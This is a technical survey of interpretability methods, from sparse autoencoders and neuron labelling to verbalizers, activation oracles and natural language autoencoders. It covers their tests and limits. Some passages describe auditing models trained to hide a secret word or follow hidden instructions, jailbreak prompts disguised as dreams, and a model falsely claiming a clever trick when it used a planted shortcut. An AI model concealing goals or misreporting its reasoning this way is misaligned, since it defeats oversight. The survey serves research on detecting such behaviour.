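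An SAE approximates an activation $x$ as a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$. An encoder computes the strengths:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so any feature whose score falls below zero drops out of the list. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

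$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. The penalty is necessary because the dictionary has more entries than the activation has numbers, so a vast number of different weighted sums would reproduce the same vector. It favours sums with few active features.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, [1, 0] for dogs, [0, 1] for lawsuits and [−0.6, −0.8] for cooking. Let the encoder use the same three vectors, with $b_d$ set to zero and each element of $b_e$ set to −0.05. For the activation [3, 0.5], the encoder computes 2.95 for dogs, 0.45 for lawsuits and −2.25 for cooking, which ReLU turns into 0. The translation is "dogs 2.95, lawsuits 0.45". For a recipe with the activation [−1.2, −1.6], only cooking is active, at 1.95. Two numbers can represent three concepts,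 provided the concepts rarely occur together.

These settings suit a penalty weight of $\lambda$ = 0.1. With $\lambda$ = 1, the best translation of [3, 0.5] is "dogs 2.5". Its squared error is 0.5 and its penalty is 2.5, for a total of 3, whereas an exact reconstruction would have no error but a penalty of 3.5. A high $\lambda$ therefore gives shorter lists, but it removes weak concepts and understates strong ones.

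Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in most detail. Some features stopped firing during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly. They chose a simple encoder because a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot extract.

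In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, reports that immunology, coding errors and deception were among the features. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature added at every word, and it brought up the bridge whatever the question. This shows that adding the feature can affect what Claude writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

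### Attaching and scoring the labels

Training produces numbered entries without names. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) set out conditions under which sparse coding recovers the true underlying features. Even under these conditions, the order of the features is undetermined, so an entry's number doesn't indicate what it represents.

Once the features are learned, a person or a language model looks at the passages on which each one fires most strongly and writes a label that fits them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an automated pipeline of this kind for an SAE on Llama-3-8B. To score a label, researchers give it to another model, which predicts from the label alone when the feature will fire. In a detection test, the model sorts passages by whether it expects the feature to fire on them. In a simulation test, it predicts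 how strongly the feature fires on each token. If a feature fires at 0, 0, 3 and 1 on "The old terrier barked" and the model, given the label "dogs", predicts 0, 0, 3 and 0, the correlation between the predicted and actual values is about 0.94.

The difficulty of a detection test depends on its passages. Suppose a feature is labeled "dogs" but fires only on terriers. Dogs are rare in random text, so the label would still separate passages about terriers from random ones almost perfectly. To expose the mistake, the test would have to include passages about other dogs, such as poodles.

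Older work on word vectors used human tests to measure readability. In the word intrusion task, a person sees several words that score highly on one dimension, plus one that does not, and must pick out the odd one. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people were right 57% of the time for ordinary dimensions and 71% for sparse ones, and a 2012 study in which sparse coding raised precision from 46% to 92%. People evidently find sparse dimensions more coherent, though a coherent group of words may still be a poor guide to what the dimension does in a network.

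SAE labels have an unusual weakness as a translation, because the decoder uses only the feature numbers and their strengths, not the labels. Swapping the labels "dogs" and "lawsuits" would not change the fraction of variance explained, and there is no fluency penalty to discourage the swap either. Any evidence that the labels are right has to come from separate tests.

### What a list of symbols can express

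An SAE's output for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas might be "Texas 4.1, capital cities 3.3, about to name a place 2.0, statements of fact 0.6" (the strengths are invented). A reader could make a good guess at the model's next word, and could also see that Texas is the strongest feature.

Such a list can hold a fair amount of information. Choosing 50 entries from a dictionary of 131,072 takes about 640 bits before counting the strengths, which is similar to the 600 bits in a 150-token paragraph.

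But the list has no grammar, so it leaves out who does what to whom. An auditor who reads "user, model, deception" can't tell whether the model is deceiving the user, suspects that the user is deceiving it, or is reading a story about deception.

A dictionary can partly get around this with entries for concepts in particular roles, such as "user as the one being deceived". If activations have the structure that McCoy and colleagues tested, an SAE might well learn entries like these. But the dictionary would have to be very large, whereas a grammar can express the same distinctions with a few rules. A thousand concepts in twenty roles need 20,000 entries, and a separate entry for every ordered pair of concepts would take a million for each kind of relation.

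### Gaps, vague labels and unstable dictionaries

The list omits part of each activation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought this had been hard to see in published results because researchers reported the rise in loss (the error in predicting the next token) on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in loss take the most computing power. An SAE might capture half of a model's features, or only a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

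Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed in a reply but pointed out that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. The estimate also concerns SAEs as they were in 2024, but the argument about scale still applies to any code that researchers judge by a small rise in loss.

Labels often make features seem more specific than they are. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "God" in their small model, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses it to explain the disappointment that followed. On closer inspection, such a feature might fire on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. The label fit the strongest activations but not all of the weaker ones.

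The dictionary can change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. The features also depend on the training data. Goodfire tried several datasets for its Llama SAE and chose a collection of chats because it gave the most effective features for chat applications.

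A feature that turns up in only one training run may still have an accurate label, since several different dictionaries can accurately describe the same network. If a dictionary has no entry for "this looks like a safety test," that is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because another run might have found it.

### Training the network to use the vocabulary

An SAE's list of features leaves something out because the network wasn't trained to use that list. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) made a transformer use such a list by inserting a codebook, a table of learned vectors called codes, into each layer. The codebook layer measures an activation's cosine similarity to every code and replaces the activation with the sum of the few most similar codes. They then trained the network further so that it could still predict text under this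 restriction.

A code is either on or off. If the codes include [3, 0] and [0, 3] and the layer keeps only one, then [3, 0.5] and [2.6, 0.3] both become [3, 0], and the later layers receive the same vector for both. With 8 codes from a table of 10,000, a codebook could transmit at most 91 bits, far fewer than the 57,344 bits of an activation in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet the researchers report only a modest loss of performance in language models of up to 410 million parameters. These models are small, and the loss might be quite different in a large one.

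Researchers can control the network directly by switching codes. They first trained a network on sequences from a finite state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. The machine had far more states than the network had neurons, and the network assigned distinct codes to the states. When the researchers activated the code for another state, the network behaved as if it were in that state. In the language models, they found codes for topics such as months of the year and negative emotions, and steered the text towards a topic by activating its codes.

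Only codes pass through a codebook, so a full list of the active codes records everything that went through. People still have to work out what each code means from the texts that activate it.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by choosing the meanings beforehand. The method places a layer of named units near a language model's output and trains each unit on labelled text to detect its concept, such as sports or business. A user can raise the "sports" unit to get text about sport. The named concepts alone are not enough to produce fluent sentences, so the method adds a parallel layer of unnamed units. These could easily carry the topic as well and make the named units redundant. To prevent this, the researchers train a classifier to detect the topic from the unnamed units, and train those units so that the classifier fails. Any information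 outside the named concepts still passes through the unnamed units, which are not readable.

Training a network to use few symbols doesn't guarantee that each symbol will have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues had tried a model in which only one neuron could be active at a time, a stricter limit than a codebook's, and many neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain the result with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off. The text has one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token with certainty after A but has to split its probability between three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron has mixed meanings and fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is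 lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

Codebook training also rewards predicting the next token accurately, so the same incentive should apply whenever codes are scarce. An SAE is less subject to it because it is trained to minimise squared error in reconstructing the activations of an already trained network.

Anthropic had earlier designed an activation function called SoLU to align features with neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* describes one hypothesis, that SoLU produces two tiers of features. Those in the first tier align with neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Those in the second tier have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, which would make them easy to miss.

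### The case for neurons

All these methods assume that a network's own units are unsuitable as symbols. Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata helped establish that view while at OpenAI, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence.

Neurons would make a convenient vocabulary. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by how strongly its neuron fires. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, but the neuron sum is exact and requires no extra training. This vocabulary covers only what the MLPs add to the residual stream, so it omits attention's contribution.

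The best-known neuron with mixed meanings belongs to InceptionV1, an early image recognition model, and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The clarification weakens the example a little. A reader who sees the label "V shape" still needs to know that it often indicates a cat.

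His stronger evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata trained versions with architectural improvements that later became standard, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also varied the size by a factor of 300 and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated concepts into single neurons.

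He also revisited the circuit that had first suggested superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. If superposition were the explanation, later neurons should recover the car feature from the combination, but he reports that none do.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

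These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, and says that including weaker activations tends to add related meanings. In 2023 his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as results of the same test. The Hindustan Times article gives a fairer comparison, using the same model as the 2023 project, GPT-2 XL. With modern tools, Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, though the standard for success may have differed from the one used in 2023.

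Arora, Wu and colleagues had already made a narrower case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that circuits, the sets of units that cause a particular output, are as sparse when built from MLP neurons as when built from SAE features. If so, using an SAE's dictionary does not make the explanation shorter, at least for the tasks they studied.

### Testing whether neuron labels predict anything

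In November, Goodfire published its measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. By Bushnaq's reasoning, even a rise of that size might correspond to a good deal of training. Still, the result suggests that the model's performance depends mostly on the strong activations.

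They then traced which neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but some were polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easy version of the detection test, because a description as broad as "dogs" would pass for a neuron that fires only on terriers. In the harder simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Using the descriptions, the researchers also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens,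 which would be difficult if the descriptions only summarised known examples.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" when it fires for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts. An existing automated label, based on when the neuron fires, does not mention John.

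They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than one meaning per neuron, because a neuron could still mean different things on different occasions. They also had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

### What readable neurons would leave unread

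Several researchers doubt that this changes much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

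Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be correct. Someone can know the main meaning of most words in a language and still not follow a conversation. Nanda makes a similar point in the Hindustan Times article with the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone who correctly labeled the two neurons "pointed objects" and "socks" would not learn about the plan from those labels.

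The evidence also depends on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Using the label "dogs" to detect passages about dogs does not meet this standard.

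The length of the translation is also a problem. GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small model, has 307,200 neurons. If 92.2% of them could be ignored in this model too, about 24,000 would remain for each token. Even if each had a perfect label, something that can write sentences would still have to pick out the few hundred that matter and work out how they relate.

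## Language models trained on labelled examples to describe activations

A language model can describe an activation in whole sentences if researchers put the activation into its prompt. In 2024 this partly worked with models not trained for the task. Researchers have since trained models, called verbalizers, on activations whose meaning they already know, and these do much better. It is less clear how much of a verbalizer's description comes from the activation and how much is guesswork.

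### Putting an activation in the place of a word

Researchers can also patch an activation from one run into another prompt in place of a word. Later layers then process it as if a word had produced it. For example, suppose the prompt is "Tell me facts about X", and the activation at "X" is replaced with one from a run in which the model had just read "Alexander the Great". The model may start writing about Alexander, although his name isn't in the prompt.

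Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, made this into a general method. They run the target model (the one under study) on a source prompt and save its activation $h_i^\ell$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. They then run a model on a different prompt and overwrite its activation at a chosen position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

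The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged if both runs use the same model, and is a learned mapping if the models differ. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer.

Using the method well depends mostly on choosing the second prompt. To identify which token a vector represents, one prompt lists random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, which encourages the model to copy whatever is in the patched position. Another prompt asks for a description. Given vectors for the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. Without any training data, the method clearly beat linear probes on six of twelve tests of factual and commonsense attributes and did about as well on five others.

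Only one vector is copied from the first run to the second, so no other information from the source prompt can reach the answer. But the layers after the patch can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. On questions that required two steps of factual reasoning, patching reached 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for ordinary generation. The patched run evidently did some of the reasoning, so its output reflected more than the contents of the vector.

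A model without this training has also never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it can fail to interpret one. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged a small Qwen model's activations over a document and patched the result into a prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt began like a scientific abstract, the outputs contained some information about the topic, but 100 of the 500 became repetitive.

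### Planting the answer

Training a model to describe activations requires examples whose meaning somebody already knows. These may be easiest to get from the first layer of an image network, where units typically respond to edges and patches of colour that a person can check against the picture. *Neurons to Words*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, covered only this layer. An activation deep inside a language model is harder to label, because it may represent an instruction from a page earlier, and nobody can check that by looking.

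Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, avoid the problem by putting known information in the target model's prompt. They give the model a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary user message. Attention carries information forward from the instruction, so the activations at later positions should reflect it. They pair these activations with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", whose answer follows from the instruction. According to Barez and colleagues, a proprietary language model writes the control prompts, questions and answers.

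The verbalizer can start as a copy of the target model. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, h)$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $q$ is the question and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the answer. This is the usual loss for predicting the next token, except that part of the prompt consists of vectors. Pan and colleagues compare it to the way researchers train models to answer questions about images.

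In some examples the verbalizer receives the activations of the control prompt and could learn to copy the instruction. In others it receives only activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, and has to detect the instruction's effect on those activations.

Planted answers are not always correct labels. If the target model doesn't follow the instruction to talk like a pirate, training still rewards the verbalizer for answering "like a pirate". Others may also have trouble using the method. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. It gives no scores for LatentQA because a broken baseline would have made the paper's own method look better by comparison.

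### Reading or guessing

Suppose the target model processes the text "United States" and a researcher asks the verbalizer which currency the country uses. The verbalizer only has to identify the country from the activations, because it learned the currency in its own training. Its correct answer is therefore not evidence that the target model's activations encoded the dollar, or even that the target model had learned about it.

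In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the published success this explanation accounts for. They define privileged information as what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internals but not from the outside, for instance by prompting it. They used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. As a control, they gave the same language model the input text and the question in plain words, without any activations. If the verbalizers were using privileged information, they should have done better than this control. LatentQA's method tied with it on Llama-3.1-8B and did worse on Ministral-8B, while Patchscopes did much worse on both.

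A second control tested whether the activations contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to work this way. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model, which answered the questions using only that text. Its average over the six kinds of fact was about 0.64, the same as LatentQA's.

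The two controls show that these tests can't rule out that the verbalizers work by reconstructing the input, but they don't show that the verbalizers do work this way. To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers wrote biographies of people who don't exist and trained the target model on them. They then gave it prompts that contained a person's name but none of the facts, and asked the verbalizer about attributes such as favourite food and country of origin. In the original version of this test, called PersonaQA, the facts fit what one might guess from the name. A shuffled version breaks this connection, and a fantasy version uses invented names and attributes.

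| Test | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of fact, Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Six kinds of fact, Ministral | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| PersonaQA, country of origin | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled, country of origin | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy, every attribute | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer probably inferred the country from the name rather than reading it from the activations, because its accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.03 after shuffling. On the shuffled version, the verbalizers' answers even fit the original facts better than they fit the facts the target model had learned. The 0.72 is twice the accuracy from the text alone, but LatentQA training also teaches the verbalizer to answer briefly, which helps when only the first 20 tokens count.

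Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the fantasy biographies to the verbalizer but not to the target model. A faithful translation would score zero, because the target's activations would not contain the biographical facts. LatentQA's method scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of the score, but the values themselves could only have come from the verbalizer.

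The zeros in the fantasy test are harder to interpret. A verbalizer that had never seen the invented words would have had to spell them out from the vectors. The vectors may not have contained the words either, since there is no particular reason for a model to retrieve a person's favourite drink when it has processed only their name.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a much broader mixture of tasks. They tested these verbalizers, which they call activation oracles, on secrets that appear neither in the input text nor in anything the verbalizer has learned.

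An oracle's prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with an activation from a film review at each of the first three question marks. The researchers found that overwriting the vectors at these positions made training unstable, so they add the activation instead, after the second layer:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at the question mark and $v_i$ is the activation to explain. If $h_i$ is [3, 4], its length is 5, so an activation of [20, 0] shrinks to [5, 0] and the sum is [8, 4]. This rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers, or the difference between two activations. But an activation of [2, 0] would also give [8, 4], so the oracle gets no information about how strong the original activation was.

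The training mixture contains about a million examples. Some come from LatentQA's dataset, and others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the remaining 600,000 or so, which need no labels, the oracle receives 1 to 20 consecutive activations from a passage and has to write up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. Training on Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

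One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original Gemma, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Guessing probably doesn't explain this result, since an oracle that always named the same one of the 20 words would be right 5% of the time. Another test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that followed hidden instructions in an encoded part of the prompt. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

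On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than methods that prompt the model without reading its activations. The best of these methods have the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...".

The researchers also gave oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about a subject such as money. An auditing agent could typically identify the subject from the oracles' descriptions, even when the prompt was innocuous. The results matched those of an existing method that needs about 100 trial runs to tune for each task.

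Karvonen and colleagues also built a version of the shuffled PersonaQA test. On the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the choice of mixture made no clear difference. They suspect the activations don't hold the facts very reliably. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form.

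So oracles can sometimes extract information that the text doesn't contain, which weakens the strongest version of the objection. But their translations are still far from dependable. An oracle that names the secret word 21% of the time is usually wrong, and because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, its wrong answers often look like its right ones.

More varied training helped, with ten of the twelve combinations of model and test doing best on the full mixture. Even with the total held at 400,000 examples, replacing many labelled examples with text prediction improved most scores, which suggests that text prediction is also useful training.

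### Sending the answer through a list of concepts

An oracle gives no indication of how it arrived at an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make part of the process visible by placing a short list of concepts between the activation and the verbalizer. An encoder scores an activation $a$ against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores at each token, and sets the rest to zero:

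$$a' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ turns the surviving scores back into a vector. This vector goes into the prompt of a second model, the decoder, which doesn't receive the original activation. The encoder's selection of concepts can't depend on the question, because the question isn't part of its input. Selecting 16 concepts out of 32,768 conveys about 196 bits, plus whatever the strengths add.

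This resembles a sparse autoencoder with a different training objective. The researchers feed 32 tokens of web text to Llama-3.1-8B, encode the activations at the last 16, and train the encoder and decoder together to predict the next 16 tokens of the text. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as marital status. To get more reliable labels than a planted instruction would give, they use only conversations in which the target model's answers to several questions agree with the label.

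With enough pretraining, the decoder answered questions about new user attributes about as well as a LatentQA verbalizer that saw the full activations. The list helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In one test, prompts tricked the target model into giving dangerous instructions, and the researchers asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for the other methods. For another disguise, removing the list at test time more than tripled the decoder's score.

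In another test, the researchers asked the target model for a prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model how it had found the number, it often claimed to have used a clever trick. The decoder and the LatentQA verbalizer were far more likely than the model to report the shortcut. Such reports are useful, but the shortcut was in the prompt, so a verbalizer that only reconstructed the prompt would also have found it. The test with disguised requests has the same limitation.

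A better test of whether the decoder reads activations adds a concept's vector to the activations for the message "Hi.", so the input text contains no clue to the concept. The decoder named the concept much more often than the LatentQA verbalizer or the target model did, although the decoder had never been trained on altered activations.

Researchers can check the decoder's answers against the list of concepts. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the time the decoder mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might have been active for reasons unrelated to the law.

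Their arithmetic example is more convincing than the claim about legal liability because an experiment on the model supports the explanation. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the error.

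### Reconstructing the text first

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often verbalizers invent details. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes and saved the activation at the last token. Each summary included the patient's name, age, sex and complaint, and usually a further medical finding. Three question-answering verbalizers, including an activation oracle and LatentQA's method, invented a name in 87–99% of cases and gave the right one in at most 9%.

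The proposed remedy, AVPO, splits the task between two models. An "inverter" reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the reconstruction was missing the relevant information.

The inverter first trains to reproduce the source text token by token. This treats "the" as just as important as a patient's name, so a further stage rewards reconstructions that preserve useful content. The inverter writes eight candidates for each activation, which receive the score

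$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ and $D$ measure how well a language model can answer a question about the gist and one about a detail from the candidate. $A$ measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers with the original text. The researchers pair a higher-scoring candidate $z^+$ with a lower-scoring one $z^-$ and minimise

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

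where $\pi$ is the inverter, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the inverter may move from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred candidate becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Simply training the inverter on the preferred candidates brought almost no benefit.

On short texts of six kinds, including news, scientific writing and chat messages, the best version scored 0.624 for Llama's activations, compared with 0.492 for the best competing method. For Mistral-Small-24B, the scores were 0.638 and 0.516. Patchscopes scored only 0.027 and 0.017 for the two models. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the model that graded the final answers had also supplied the rewards during training. The reconstructions also became repetitive. In 37% of the best version's outputs for Llama,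 at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

On the patient notes, AVPO invented names in only 10% of cases. The rate was 6% before the preference stage, so most of the benefit seems to come from the split into two models. A model that answers from a written reconstruction can presumably detect that it contains no name. But AVPO gave the correct name only 3% of the time, and its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70% during the preference stage, the same score as a model given no text. AVPO did better on broader questions, such as the aim of a harmful request, scoring 0.77 against 0.66 for the best competing method.

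Zhao and colleagues reward the inverter for recovering the input, which Li and colleagues worry that verbalizers do anyway. "Faithful" here means faithful to the target model's input text. An ideal inverter would return the patient's summary word for word and never mention a diagnosis that the target model had inferred but not written down.

### Questions that suggest their answers

An oracle's scores also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on LatentQA's data and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" are about the same behaviour, but the second question contains a possible explanation, so the oracle can just answer yes.

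The oracles also confidently invented answers. When tested on a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such inventions harder to recognise than those in descriptions generated without a question, because an oracle can build a plausible story around whatever the question mentions. They note that their training recipe, which used a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

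The researchers wanted to know whether a verbalizer trained by reconstruction, their main method, would make a good starting point for an oracle. It did better than an ordinary copy of Claude, but a much simpler preparation called PastLens was often just as good and took less compute. In PastLens, a model receives one activation and learns to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that preceded it. This may work well because the oracle tests mostly reward recovering the context, though the researchers don't establish the reason. After too much PastLens training (two or three million examples), the oracles ignored the question in one of the tests and produced guesses at the preceding tokens instead.

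Jakkli, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, also reports largely negative results from trying oracles on a range of safety-relevant tasks. Jakkli attributes these results to the training data and methods, and suggests training on models' reasoning and teaching oracles to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, worked on two of the problems, false answers and answers too vague to be wrong. They propose training on better conversations and on text the target model wrote, using activations from several layers at once, and injecting the activation into the prompt more strongly. They expect the largest gains to come from a better training task that needs no labels.

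Even with better training, the question would still influence the answer. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the model represents its user as Russian, a "yes" may be based on the activation or may just be a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the same claim is stronger evidence when it appears in a description written without any question, because nothing in the prompt suggested it.

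## Natural language autoencoders: from activation to English and back

Training a verbalizer to write descriptions without a question to answer is hard because examples are scarce. Nobody has a correct description to train on for an activation from the middle of an ordinary conversation. As Anthropic points out, nobody can check a proposed description directly either.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets around this by translating twice. The verbalizer turns an activation into English, and a reconstructor turns the English back into a vector. A description counts as good if the reconstructed vector is close to the original activation. Researchers can measure this for any activation without a label, so they can train on any text they run through the target model.

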